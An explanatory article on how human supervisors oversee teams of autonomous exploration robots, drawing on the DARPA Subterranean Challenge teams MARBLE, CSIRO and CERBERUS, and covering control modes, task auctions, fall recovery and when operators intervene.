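# Human supervision of long-duration autonomous robot missions: how much is needed, and when operators should intervene

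## What is loose supervision, and what counts as a strategic intervention?

Autonomous field robots explore places such as mines, caves, forests, the seabed and other planets, and make most of their own decisions about where to go and how to get there. A human supervisor, or operator, usually follows the mission from a distance, studies the maps and images the robots send back, and may give them commands. Under loose supervision, the robots carry on whether or not a command arrives, while the supervisor monitors them, answers their requests and rarely steps in. There is a fair amount of field evidence on how much human attention such missions need, and when they need it.

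One example is a mission on 23 September 2021, when Dan Riley, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, supervised four robots from a computer at the entrance to an underground course in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky. Two were Spots, four-legged machines that can climb stairs, and two were Huskies, wheeled vehicles that carried radio relays to drop along the way. Riley belonged to Team MARBLE, a University of Colorado group, and according to Roaten's *Subterranean Showdown*, he was the only one of its 16 members who could issue commands during the hour-long mission. He drove each robot through the entrance manually, which took 75 seconds at most, and then let it explore. He took manual control again five times. The radio network reached most of the ground the robots covered, but Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023) report in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean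 Environments* that robots passed three target objects in spots where they could not contact the supervisor.

MARBLE competed in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a three-year, $82 million competition that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran to speed up work on underground robots. The course combined tunnels, urban underground structures and caves, and no team knew its layout in advance. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) summarises the rules. Each team had 30 minutes to set up and 60 minutes to search, and only the human supervisor could manage the robots during the run. DARPA had placed 40 artifacts on the course, such as backpacks, drills, cell phones and mannequins that stood for survivors. A team earned one point for each report that named the right kind of artifact and put it within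 5 metres of its true position. DARPA capped the number of reports to discourage guessing. Biggie and colleagues give the cap as 40, but Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), who worked with the rival team of the Australian research agency CSIRO, give it as 45 in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. The best score was 23 points, and MARBLE came third with 18.

MARBLE's engineers wrote that independent robots left their supervisor free to "loosely supervise the mission and make high-impact strategic decisions". Both loose supervision and high-impact strategic decisions need defining.

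### From driving to watching

The older and broader idea is supervisory control. A machine with its own sensors, motors and computer makes decisions for limited periods and under limited conditions, while a person monitors it remotely, reprograms it from time to time, or takes direct control. The person and the computer can share a task by working on it simultaneously, or trade it so that only one does it at a time. Riley's mission relied almost entirely on trading. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), which drew on factories and control rooms, described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

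Several control modes lie between driving a robot and only watching it. They differ in whether the operator or the robot chooses the goal, the route to it, and the moment-by-moment motion along the route.

| Mode | Goal | Route | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Waypoint navigation | Operator | Robot | Robot |
| Directed autonomy | Robots, except where the operator assigns a task or shifts priorities | Robot | Robot |
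| Full autonomy | Robots | Robot | Robot |

In teleoperation, a person drives the robot. MARBLE's supervisor sent the robot velocity commands with an Xbox controller while watching compressed images from its front camera, which arrived about once a second. These commands set how fast a Spot walks and which way it turns, but the robot's own controller still places its feet.

A waypoint is a location that the operator sets, typically by moving a marker on a map. The robot plans its own path there and avoids obstacles, so one command can cover several minutes of travel.

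In directed autonomy, nobody needs to set goals. Robinson and colleagues describe the CSIRO version, which the team found to be the most effective mode in the competition. The software generates tasks, mostly exploration, and the robots bid for them, so each task goes to the robot best placed and equipped to do it. The operator can assign a particular task, or mark a region on the map as more important and leave the robots to determine which of them goes. If the operator does nothing, the robots keep exploring.

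Full autonomy removes even that influence. The robots choose and carry out every task without operator commands.

A mission seldom stays in one mode. Robinson and colleagues later ran half-hour missions in which operators could intervene as they liked. Directed autonomy took up 70% of mission time, full autonomy 12%, and teleoperation a small share. Neither "autonomous" nor "human-controlled" fully describes such a mission.

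### Why one number misdescribes a mission

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed ten levels of automation to describe how a person and a computer share control of a remotely operated undersea vehicle. In the simplified form that later writers usually cite, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without waiting for the person, then informs them always at level 7, on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

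The scale works well for a single decision, but a mission contains many kinds of decision, which can sit at very different levels. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split a system's work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

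In the CSIRO team's search for artifacts, acquisition was highly automated, with the robots moving about and taking their own pictures. On-board software detected possible artifacts and estimated their positions. Its designers had to accept many false alarms, because a stricter detector would have missed real objects in an unfamiliar place, so a person checked each detection's picture and position before sending it to the scoring server. Navigation was at about level 7, because the robots acted and the display showed the operator what they were doing. Reporting was at about level 5, because nothing was sent without approval. Averaging the two gives level 6, at which the operator has a few seconds to veto, but nobody on the mission worked that way.

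The phrase "full autonomy" can mislead readers in the same way. Robinson and colleagues compared missions with an intervening operator against missions in what they called the autonomy condition, where the operator could not steer the robots even when one was plainly stuck. The operator still reviewed every artifact report, though, and a safety observer followed each robot with an emergency stop. The team had also set out the radio relays beforehand, because placing them needed a person's judgement. The design sensibly isolates the value of steering, but it can't show how robots would score with no human at all.

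Splitting the work into four functions also has critics. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match practice. This objection matters most when a designer uses the model to predict performance. Here the model only has to record who does what on a mission, and it is still more useful for that than a single number.

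### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A second set of terms, common in policy writing, describes a person's role in the system's actions. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. A person on the loop lets the system act and can override it. A person out of the loop neither approves nor overrides its actions.

These labels, like the levels, apply to one kind of action at a time. Riley was in the loop for artifact reports because he decided which to submit. He was on the loop for navigation because he could see each robot's goal and planned path and could replace them. When a robot walked beyond radio range, for instance by going round a corner, he was out of the loop for that robot until it came back, even though nobody had switched modes.

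"Out of the loop" also has a psychological meaning. Human-factors researchers use it for an operator who is no longer involved in the task and has lost situation awareness as a result, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation partly as a remedy for this. An operator who is on the loop by design can still be out of it in the psychological sense, with a working override but no idea that it is time to use it.

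### Purpose and form

An intervention is any command that changes what an autonomous robot would otherwise have done. Approving an artifact report is supervision but not intervention, because the robot continues as before. A strategic intervention changes where the mission's effort goes or which risks it takes. A local intervention gets a robot past an immediate difficulty without changing the mission plan.

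Whether an intervention is strategic or troubleshooting depends on its purpose, not on whether the command is high-level, such as a waypoint or a priority region, or low-level, such as a push on a joystick. About 22 minutes into MARBLE's run, for example, one of the Spots faced dense fog that its software could not plan a path through. Riley drove it by hand for ten minutes, using the camera pictures. Then he handed control back, and the robot explored new areas on the far side and reported more artifacts. His steering was strategic because its purpose was to open up a part of the course that the robots would otherwise have left unsearched.

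The other combinations also occur. Later in the same run, Riley drove a Husky for 24 seconds to keep it from leaving the course, a low-level, local intervention. Operators in the CSIRO experiments set waypoints for two main reasons, though the command looked the same on the screen in both cases. The first reason was strategic, to send robots first to areas likely to hold many artifacts. The second was local, to get them through spaces where they tended to make errors.

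Biggie and colleagues call all five of their supervisor's interventions "strategic", which is too generous under the definition used here. Two of the five were commands to keep Huskies from leaving the course. The planner already treated the area outside as explored, so the robots should not have gone there anyway. These two commands may have changed nothing, in which case they hardly count as interventions.

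This exposes a weakness in the definition, which depends on what the robot would have done without the command. A mission log contains only what the robot did. A command's effect can also differ from its purpose. In one of the CSIRO missions, an added obstacle left a narrow gap that held up robots working alone, and in the matching mission an operator got them through. The gap was a local problem, but a whole section of the course lay behind it. The most useful test is probably to ask what the robots would have searched, and what risks they would have faced, without the command. The answer will sometimes be a guess, but it is still a better guide than counting joystick movements, because a ten-minute drive and a single click can matter equally.

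### Why supervision is often loose by necessity

Communication delay often leaves designers little choice but loose supervision, whether or not they trust their robots. To drive a robot remotely, an operator needs a current picture and commands that take effect at once. If the robot moves at speed *v* and the time between taking a picture and receiving the operator's response is *T*, the robot travels *v* × *T* before that response has any effect. At half a metre per second with a two-second delay, that is one metre, which is tolerable in a wide tunnel but dangerous at the top of a staircase. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so the round trip takes at least six, and the same robot would travel at least 180 metres, too far for anyone to drive it remotely.

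An intermittent link is worse than a steady delay because the operator cannot allow for the dropouts. Riley tried for 200 seconds to drive a Spot down a flight of stairs by the course's mock subway platform. The robot could not plan the descent itself because its laser scanner covered only 16.5 degrees above and below the horizontal and missed the steps below it. A human driver should have been able to help, but the attempt failed because the connection kept dropping. A waypoint works much better over such a link because it has to get through only once.

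Better radio would not remove the problem altogether, because an operator can drive only one robot at a time. MARBLE found communications in the final easier than it had expected, good enough to add live camera pictures it had not originally planned for. But while Riley drove one robot through the fog, the other three still had to manage without him.

A robot's behavior is critical when it needs help and nobody answers. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, defines a semi-autonomous system as one that can operate alone under some conditions but may need human intervention to reach its goals. His example is the Mars rover Curiosity, which enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers on Earth to work out a new plan. Zilberstein calls a system's state live if the system can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and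 a dead end if no help would be enough. A rover that keeps its battery charged and listens for instructions is in a live state, but it reaches a dead end if it drains its battery and cannot recharge.

Asking for help protects a robot from only some problems. In *Execution Monitoring for Long-Term Autonomous Mobile Robots in Outdoor Scenarios*, Bohne and Kisliuk sort a robot's problems into those it solves itself, those it recognises and reports to an operator, and those it never notices. When the communication link is down, operators can't receive reports, so the robot has to stay in a live state until someone can read them. That may take a few minutes in a cave and far longer on missions that last months.

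## What must robots be able to do alone before a person can step back?

A robot that waits safely for its link to return makes no progress on its search. To continue a mission without commands, it needs to know where it is, map its surroundings, choose somewhere new to explore and avoid hazards on the way. It has to share the work with other robots and get its findings back to the supervisor. It also needs a sensible response to losing contact and some way to recover when it falls over or a part breaks. A person has to do any of these things the robot can't, and *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the link is often too weak for this underground.

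Team MARBLE's system is a useful worked case because Biggie and colleagues published the design along with a detailed account of what went wrong.

### Position and map

Satellite positioning doesn't work underground, and cameras are unreliable in darkness and dust. MARBLE's robots relied mainly on lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances to surrounding surfaces, and on an inertial sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. A program called LIO-SAM compared each new scan with earlier ones to work out how the robot had moved. Small errors added up, so when the robot returned to a place it had scanned before, the program matched the two scans to correct the accumulated drift, a step known as loop closure. The method is less reliable in long, smooth tunnels, where scans are much the same from one metre to the next, and in fog, which interferes with the laser.

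The four robots also needed a common coordinate system so that their maps would fit together and their artifact reports would give the right locations. A small error in a robot's starting heading causes a position error that grows with distance. To place an object within the permitted 5 metres after travelling a kilometre, a robot had to start with its heading correct to within 0.29 degrees. MARBLE's engineers measured each robot's starting position by surveying reflective prisms mounted on it. In early tests the heading was off by about 0.7 degrees, enough to misplace an object a kilometre away by 12 metres. Mounting the prisms further apart, on a longer bar, cut the error to about 0.13 degrees, or a little over 2 metres at the same distance.

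Each robot stored its map as cubes 15 centimetres wide and marked every cube as occupied, free or unknown. Whole maps were too large to keep sending over a weak network, so the robots sent only the latest changes. When a robot received part of a teammate's map, it filled in only the cubes it still had marked as unknown, so a teammate's mistake, such as a misplaced wall, could not block a passage it had already found open.

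### Choosing a route and staying on it

The exploration software grew a tree of possible paths through the area near the robot. It also kept a sparser graph of everything explored so far, which the robot used to leave dead ends and to find its way home. At each step the software first evaluated the nearby path that best continued the robot's current direction. It accepted that path if it would reveal enough unseen space and lead far enough from places where other robots had been. If the path failed either test, the software searched the other nearby paths, and then the distant ones. It used a good enough path because calculating how much new space a path will reveal takes a lot of computation, and the robots had only an hour.

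The same search also avoided hazards. Before adding a position to the tree, the software checked the map directly below it for ground and rejected the position if the height changed too much under the robot's body. It found no ground beyond the edge of the mock subway platform, so both Spots searched the platform thoroughly without walking off it. For the wheeled Huskies, the software also checked how rough the ground was. The Spots could ignore the height limit wherever the map had a stair label, which let them climb steps that a Husky had to avoid.

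The course could also change. One Spot walked under a trap door, which then closed. About ten seconds after one of its cameras recorded the closed door, the software had marked the nearby routes through it as blocked. No robot collided with anything during the hour.

### Dividing the ground

MARBLE's robots avoided each other's areas mainly by sharing their past tracks, so nobody had to assign them sectors. Once a second, each robot broadcast its position, its current goal and the artifacts it had found, plus the latest data from any teammates it had heard from. Two robots that were out of range of each other could therefore exchange tracks through a third. The exploration software measured the distance between the end of a possible path and everywhere the teammates had been. If that distance was greater than the robots' mapping range, the path led to ground those teammates had not covered.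 In the final, this made one robot turn away from the route of a robot launched before it. The method also tolerates old information fairly well, because an old track still shows where a teammate has searched.

If two robots chose conflicting goals, the software picked the next closest goal. If their paths came within 2 metres of each other, the lower-priority robot stopped and let the other pass, because the planner was too slow to steer round a moving robot.

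*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer way to share work, tested with one operator and a mixed team of robots in a Swiss quarry. Each robot scores the available jobs by distance, battery use and its own equipment, and leaves a job alone if a teammate has registered a higher score. This suits scientific missions, where only some robots carry the right instrument. However, a robot has to claim each job from a central list at mission control before starting it, so the method depends on the network more than MARBLE's did. The operator also placed the exploration points, because the researchers thought a person would be better at picking out distant features. Exploration therefore required more work from the operator than it did in the 2021 system.

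### When to stop exploring and report

An artifact report is no use until it reaches the supervisor, but a robot that keeps returning to deliver reports explores very little. MARBLE's robots chose between exploring and returning to report using a decision method called BOBCAT (Behaviors, Objectives and Binary States for Coordinated Autonomous Tasks). Riley, the supervisor in the final, had developed it with his colleague Eric Frew.

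BOBCAT starts with monitors, each of which checks one yes-or-no condition and returns 1 or 0. The communication monitor returns 1 if the robot has received a message from the base station in the last three seconds. The artifact monitor, which contains the reporting rule, returns 1 if the robot has at least three unreported artifacts, or if it detected its oldest unreported artifact at least five minutes ago.

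Objectives are what the mission needs. Each has a weight for its importance and returns either that weight or 0, depending on the monitors. The objective of finding artifacts is always active. The objective of reporting them returns its weight only when the artifact monitor reads 1, and the objective of maintaining contact returns its weight only when the communication monitor reads 0.

The robot's possible actions are called behaviours, and MARBLE used five: explore, go to a set goal, stop, drop a relay, and go home. Each behaviour adds up the outputs of the objectives it serves. For a robot that carries no relays and has no command from the supervisor, the two most important scores are:

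- explore = finding artifacts
- go home = reporting artifacts + maintaining contact

A selection policy then in effect picks the behaviour with the highest score. BOBCAT repeats the calculation whenever a monitor's output or a weight changes.

For example, finding artifacts might have a weight of 1, reporting them 3, and maintaining contact 0.5. These weights are invented, not MARBLE's real settings.

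| Situation | Explore | Go home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In contact, nothing to report | 1 | 0 | Explores |
| Out of contact, nothing to report | 1 | 0.5 | Explores |
| Out of contact, three unreported artifacts | 1 | 3.5 | Turns back |
| The same, with the explore weight raised to 4 | 4 | 3.5 | Keeps exploring |

In the third row, the robot heads for its starting point but seldom has to go all the way. Once it is back in range and has delivered its reports, both terms in the go-home score fall to 0, and it resumes exploring without a command.

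Because the robot adds the scores together, the team can't tune each weight separately. If maintaining contact had a weight of 2 instead of 0.5, the robot in the last row would turn back, by a score of 5 to 4. With the explore weight at its original 1, the robot would turn back every time it lost contact and would hardly search beyond the network. The supervisor's commands enter the calculation as one more weighted objective. A supervisor who wants a robot to stay out longer has to change the setting while the robot is in contact.

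Waiting for three artifacts before reporting saves trips, but if the robot breaks down before it gets back, its findings are lost. The five-minute limit reduces that risk for a robot that finds one object and then nothing else. The report can still take longer than five minutes to arrive, because the limit covers only the time the robot keeps exploring after a find, not the walk back.

### Keeping and losing contact

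MARBLE tried to shorten those walks by extending the radio network. Each Husky could carry six relay beacons and lower them to the ground behind it. The software chose where to drop them based on the state of the connection, the distance travelled and whether the robot had just turned a corner, since rock blocks radio. The supervisor could also order a drop. The robots and beacons formed a mesh network, in which each radio relays messages for the others, so a Spot deep in the course could send a report without going back to the entrance.

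Because a weak link can carry only limited data, the team's software gave each type of message a priority and sent artifact reports before maps. Live camera pictures from the Spots had low priority but still made up about 41% of the 125 megabytes that crossed the network in the final, because the network had spare capacity. For data that goes out of date, such as a robot's position, the software kept only the latest message. It kept artifact reports in a growing list and sent the whole list each time, so one successful message could deliver every report a robot had missed sending.

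The picture for each artifact report was sent separately, also at low priority. By default, BOBCAT treated an artifact as unreported until the base station had received its picture. This makes sense because the supervisor needed the picture to judge the report, but a slow connection could cause a robot to turn back even after the report had arrived.

When a robot without relays lost contact completely, it kept exploring or turned back according to its scores. After a Husky carrying a relay had been out of contact for ten seconds, the weight for extending communications counted towards going home instead of dropping a relay. This encouraged the Husky to drive back into range before dropping its relay, so the relay would have something to connect to.

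The final was a fairly easy test of all this, because the network covered most of the ground the robots explored. It provides little evidence of how the reporting rule would perform in a mine where robots are out of range most of the time.

### Where MARBLE's autonomy ended

The robots mapped nearly half of the course, and 15 of the 40 artifacts lay in parts that no robot reached. Biggie and colleagues blame tight passages, slippery surfaces and stairs leading down.

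The tight passages stopped the robots because the team had deliberately set cautious values for each robot's width and height. Some margin was necessary, since at a resolution of 15 centimetres, an error of one cube on each side would make a one-metre-wide passage look 30 centimetres narrower. But the margin was larger than one Spot needed. The robot would not enter a narrow cave passage on its own, but after Riley drove it through, it came back out by itself. A corridor with a low ceiling also stopped the Spots, which could crouch but had no software to decide when to do so.

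The software did not plan routes down stairs because the lidar missed steps below the robot. Even with a better view, the robot would have needed extra software to turn round first, because a Spot can safely descend stairs only backwards.

One of the Spots fell on the slippery rock 39 minutes and 46 seconds into the run. DARPA had deliberately made some surfaces slippery, and many people slipped there when they walked the course afterwards. The sudden movement also threw off the robot's position estimate, and a long, winding corridor that did not exist appeared on its map. About three minutes before the fall, one of the Huskies had stopped with a hardware fault, which the team later linked to vibration of its computer.

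These two failures cut the fleet's utilisation from 92% to 73%. The figures match a simple count of robot time. The four robots entered the course one after another over the first 11 minutes, which used up about 8% of the hour's 240 robot-minutes, and the failures used up another 43. This measure counts a robot as in use even while it waits for a teammate to pass or walks home with a report, so 73% overstates the time spent searching.

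The team attributes none of the three terrain problems to the planner itself. That is fair to the path-finding method, but the size margins were planner settings, and it makes little difference to a supervisor which component keeps a robot out of a passage. A deeper limitation is that the robots could not weigh a risk against its possible benefit. In *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, Biggie and Heckman write that the autonomy system stayed out of the narrow cave because a robot was more likely to get stuck there, while Riley judged the risk worth taking. Biggie and Heckman argue that common decision methods have no adequate way to weigh risk in the context of a mission, and they call for better ones.

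BOBCAT had the same gap. Its "be safe" objective was triggered only by another robot nearby. The scores did not include the chance of getting stuck or the value of unexplored ground beyond an obstacle. The team could have added such terms, but someone would still have had to estimate them for a place no robot had seen.

The robots' software also missed some artifacts. It reported an object only after finding it in several images, which reduced false alarms, but 10 of its 21 reports of visible objects were still false. Of the 11 visible objects for which the team scored points, the software supplied 6, and Riley found the other 5 in camera pictures. Biggie and colleagues count all 5 as missed by the software, although their appendix shows that two robots correctly reported one of them later in the run. Air vents were the clearest failure, and the team scored none of the four. The team had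 trained the software on a vent that looked different from the ones on the course, and the software sometimes mistook white walls for vents.

### Getting up after a fall

MARBLE's engineers named three abilities that might have saved the fallen Spot: detecting the fall, standing up again, and resetting its position estimate. Researchers have made clear progress on getting robots to stand up after a fall.

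In tests for *FR-Net* (2025), a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, got up from lying positions on grass, small stones, stairs and ground with gaps. These surfaces are much more like a cave floor than a flat laboratory floor is. The software learns to estimate the robot's state, including its contacts with the ground, from limited sensor data, which helps if the robot's cameras are facing the floor.

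*Stand, Walk, Navigate* (2025) addresses the next step, getting back to the mission, by combining fall recovery with camera-based navigation on a low-cost four-legged robot with wheels. The recovery software trained on 100,000 fallen poses, generated by dropping a simulated robot from 1 to 2 metres. A recovery counts as successful only when exactly four feet are touching the ground, the body is at about the right height above the terrain, and the robot is upright and stable. The check needs to be this strict because a robot that starts walking while half upright will probably fall again.

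Work on humanoid robots suggests that a robot in the field must also cope with disturbances and recover from falls without damaging itself. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), the robot got up on slippery ground while carrying 2.7 kilograms. It also stayed on its feet after its motors lost all power for half a second. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) tested falls on flat ground, off a raised platform and on stairs, with five trials in each setting. A version of the software without vision sometimes got the robot standing only after its upper body had hit the ground unsafely. A version with a depth camera more often recovered without such impacts. This matters for an exploration robot because a lidar broken in a fall could end the mission even if the robot gets back up.

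These tests cover falling and getting up, mostly in small numbers of trials, and none took place during an underground mission. They also leave the third item on MARBLE's list largely unresolved. If the Spot had only stood up, it would have continued with a wrong position estimate and added more false corridors to the map. To continue safely, it would have had to detect that its estimate was wrong and match its surroundings to the map it had made before the fall.

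### Noticing that something is wrong

MARBLE's robots were poor at detecting their own failures. BOBCAT's 11 monitors covered commands, nearby robots, relays, communication and unreported artifacts, but none checked whether the robot was upright, its position estimate made sense or its hardware was working. About 20 minutes into the run, Riley, not the robot, noticed that one Spot had a localization error. The error caused the Spot to get stuck on a corner on its way home. A few minutes earlier, the same robot had drifted and then recovered by loop closure once it returned to a main corridor, so the software could correct some errors if the robot happened to reach familiar ground.

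It would be easy to add a monitor to BOBCAT that returns 1 when the robot has failed, but hard to decide when it should return 1. Bohne and Kisliuk built a set of such monitors for a farm robot in 2023, covering problems such as bad weather, failed charging and faulty sensors. In ten simulated runs of about five hours each, the system responded as expected in 95.89% of cases on average. Simple remedies often worked, such as waiting, restarting a component, moving slightly or trying again. Eight of the ten runs finished, and the other two ended when the robot could not dock with its charger.

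That result is encouraging, but the researchers both chose the faults and designed the monitors to detect them, so the test is weak evidence about faults nobody had thought of. The only two missed faults came from the check that compared the robot's own estimate of the distance it had travelled with the distance from satellite positioning. That check cannot be used underground, where there is no satellite signal.

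Field results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed, but tight passages look more manageable than they did in 2021. In *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (2026), a legged ANYmal robot explored a section of the Løkken mine with narrow passages and gaps at the side, then returned to its starting point. It used a detailed elevation map alongside the kind of three-dimensional map that MARBLE used, and its depth cameras helped it choose its steps. MARBLE's engineers had suggested a more detailed local map for this purpose. This one successful mission shows that the approach can work, but more missions would be needed to show how often it does.

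Recovery from broken hardware still depends mostly on having other robots. Oberacker and colleagues recommend that at least two robots be able to fill each role, so that losing one does not end the mission. Water damage disabled one of their five robots early in the final test campaign, and the other four completed 14 of 17 measurement tasks. Two of them could take over the lost robot's scouting, but only the lost robot could detect rocks automatically, so the operator had to find rocks in the camera images and mark them by hand.

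The same mission shows that robots are still far from diagnosing themselves. A software and network fault kept a Spot from running its autonomous program at the start, and the operator had to troubleshoot it during the mission. A Husky was working, but its software recorded it as planning for 80.8% of the mission and idle for another 8.9%, probably because it had never received confirmation that a job was its own. A supervisor who relied on that record would have intervened unnecessarily.

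## How does a supervisor steer a mission without driving the robots?

Even when robots can explore and report by themselves, a supervisor still has to decide which robot goes in first, which parts of the site deserve the most effort and how much risk to accept. The two teams that tied for the top score in the 2021 final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge gave their supervisors quite different tools for making these decisions. Team CERBERUS, an international group of universities and companies, relied on four-legged ANYmal robots, and its supervisor gave each one its own task. CSIRO's team entered two Spots, two large tracked vehicles and two drones. Its ground robots divided the work among themselves while the supervisor adjusted their priorities.

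### The decisions left to a person

| Decision | What a person may know that the robots don't |
|---|---|
| Launch order | Which machines have proved reliable in similar places, and which the team can afford to lose |
| Which areas matter most | What kind of place lies ahead, and where people or objects are likely to be |
| Which robot goes where | How each machine has coped with stairs, mud or rails before |
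| Where to place relays | Which junction several robots will need later, and whether a relay would block the way |
| When a robot should return | What the other robots have found, and what the robot could usefully do next |
| What risk to accept | What losing the robot would cost at this point in the mission |
| When to stop exploring | How long it will take to check the reports that have already come in |

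CSIRO usually launched a Spot first, because it could cross the widest range of ground, and then a tracked vehicle to extend the radio network behind it. The CERBERUS supervisor sent in two ANYmals. While they explored, he drove a tethered rover to the point where the course split into tunnel, urban and cave sections, and parked it there as a radio hub.

Launching a robot can also be the last decision a supervisor makes about it. CERBERUS's drones at the 2019 and 2020 events flew without any human supervision after take-off, according to Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues (2022), in *CERBERUS*. In the 2021 final, the team launched a drone with 18 minutes left to search the upper part of a cave chamber, but it explored the space above the staging area instead. Tranzatto and colleagues explain that the team had no way to mark that space as out of bounds and had not used an old function that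 would have taken the drone through the entrance gate before it started exploring. A safety pilot landed the drone, and it did not fly again.

Judging how valuable an area is to explore is especially hard to automate. CSIRO's engineers tried software that estimated how much new space a robot would see from each destination. Robots then tended to leave narrow tunnels and doorways for more open areas, although getting through narrow openings was critical to the search. The engineers went back to giving every exploration task the same reward, and the supervisor decided which ones deserved more.

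Judging risk can take experience that the robots may not have. In both half-hour preliminary runs, CSIRO lost a Spot to a fall on the rail tracks in the urban section within about ten minutes, each time out of radio contact. The rules barred teams from using maps or other data from those runs in the final, but the supervisor remembered both falls and lowered the priority of the region leading to the tracks. In the final, the Spot avoided the fall. It lost contact on its way to the mock subway platform, climbed the stairs, explored the platform and came down by another flight, all without a command. A supervisor can't call a robot back from a hazard beyond radio range, so they have to decide whether to steer it away before it loses contact.

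How much risk to accept also depends on whether the robots are needed for later runs. In the second preliminary run, CERBERUS kept all its robots within radio range, mainly to preserve them for the final. The robots explored less new ground than they had the day before, and the score fell from 7 points to 6. In the final, with no later run to save them for, the team let the robots go out of range again.

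On both teams, a person decided where to place relays. CSIRO had written software to drop them automatically but did not use it in competition, because a badly placed relay could make a narrow tunnel impassable. CERBERUS had no such software, and its robots placed only three of the eight relays they carried. Tranzatto and colleagues say this was because the supervisor could rely on the robots to come back into range by themselves and was too busy to think about where relays should go.

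The two teams also ended the hour differently. In the last seven minutes, CERBERUS's supervisor sent no new exploration goals. He chose which of the artifacts already on his screen to report, and used up all 45 permitted reports. CSIRO's supervisor was still driving a tracked vehicle through the cave, trying to get close enough to the two fallen Spots to collect their data. The vehicle made contact with one of them in the final minutes. CSIRO scored its last point with 25 seconds left, tying CERBERUS at 23, but CERBERUS won the tie-break because it had scored its last point earlier. The result was too close to show when a supervisor should stop exploring.

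### Bidding for tasks

CSIRO's supervisor could influence all the ground robots at once by changing the value of a task.

Each robot searches the shared map for places where ground it could cross meets unknown space, and groups neighbouring places into exploration tasks. It then works out what each task is worth to it:

value = *r* × *λ*^*t*

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *t* is the time the robot would need to reach and finish it, and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. A task is therefore worth less to a robot that is further away. The robot keeps a short, ordered list of tasks it intends to do. Its bid for a new task is how much adding that task would increase the value of the list.

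The robots broadcast their bids, and the highest bid wins. Each robot applies the same rule to the bids it hears, so no central computer has to run the auction, and two robots deep in a cave can keep dividing the work when neither can reach the base. A broken link can lead two robots to take the same task, or leave one unaware that a teammate has finished it. They settle such conflicts when they next make contact. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), the CSIRO team's account of its earlier system, notes that robots competing for the same task are usually close enough to communicate, which limits the problem.

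The auction also includes tasks other than exploration. A robot with unsent data can create a task to return towards the base, and a teammate that is nearer and already has a copy of the data can make the trip instead.

The supervisor steers this auction by drawing a priority region on the map, which raises or lowers the value of the tasks inside it. The robots then bid again with the new values. In an invented example, two robots bid on three tasks. Each task has a reward of 10, *λ* is 0.9 per minute, and each robot can hold only one exploration task at a time.

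| Task | Time for robot A | Value to A | Time for robot B | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the cave | 2 min | 8.1 | 5 min | 5.9 |
| Explore the tunnel | 4 min | 6.6 | 3 min | 7.3 |
| Explore the offices | 9 min | 3.9 | 8 min | 4.3 |

Robot A takes the cave and robot B takes the tunnel, which leaves no robot for the offices. The supervisor thinks survivors are most likely to be in the offices and draws a region there that triples the reward to 30. The offices are now worth 11.6 to A and 12.9 to B, more than anything else on either robot's list. B bids higher, so it leaves the tunnel for the offices, and A keeps the cave, its next best choice. The supervisor has redirected the team with one command, without having to choose which robot to send.

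Raising the reward for the offices to only 15 would not have changed B's choice, because the offices would have been worth 6.5 to B, still less than the tunnel. The reward has to pass about 17 before B chooses the offices, and a busy supervisor has no easy way of knowing that. For this reason, the CSIRO team added priority levels alongside rewards. A task at a higher level, however far away, comes before every task at a lower level, so the supervisor can put the offices first without guessing what reward to set.

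The supervisor can also limit a region to certain robots or certain kinds of task. Suppose the offices lie at the top of some stairs that only A can climb. If B hasn't seen the stairs yet, it bids as if the way were clear. If the supervisor limits the region to A, A goes to the offices and B stays in the tunnel. A strongly negative region works as a fence, so the supervisor can use one to keep robots away from rail tracks.

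A box on the map works less well in unexplored places, where nobody knows how big it should be. By the 2021 final, CSIRO had added a second kind of region, based on routes. The supervisor marks a spot such as a doorway, and the software changes the value of every task whose shortest route from the base passes through it. Tasks in rooms that the robots later discover behind the doorway get the same change automatically. Robinson and colleagues call this particularly effective for spaces of unknown extent. It depends on the map, though, so if a robot found a shorter way into the offices through another door, tasks in the rooms served by the new route would presumably lose the change.

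CSIRO's team came to this method gradually. At its first competition event, in 2019, its robots could already explore by themselves, but the operators preferred to set waypoints because they had had little training with the new mode. Waypoints needed a good radio link, and the link was poor. By the next event, the robots were exploring and returning by themselves but tended to clump together, so the team adopted bidding. In its 2021 account, the team still described the region tool as powerful but sometimes difficult to use, and said its engineers were looking for simpler ways to do common things, such as giving a task to a particular robot. In the final, the supervisor could assign a task to a particular robot by clicking on the task's marker on the map.

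MARBLE's supervisor had similar influence through the BOBCAT weights, but these affected how one robot chose between behaviours, while CSIRO's regions affected where the whole team chose to go.

### CERBERUS: a task and a time limit

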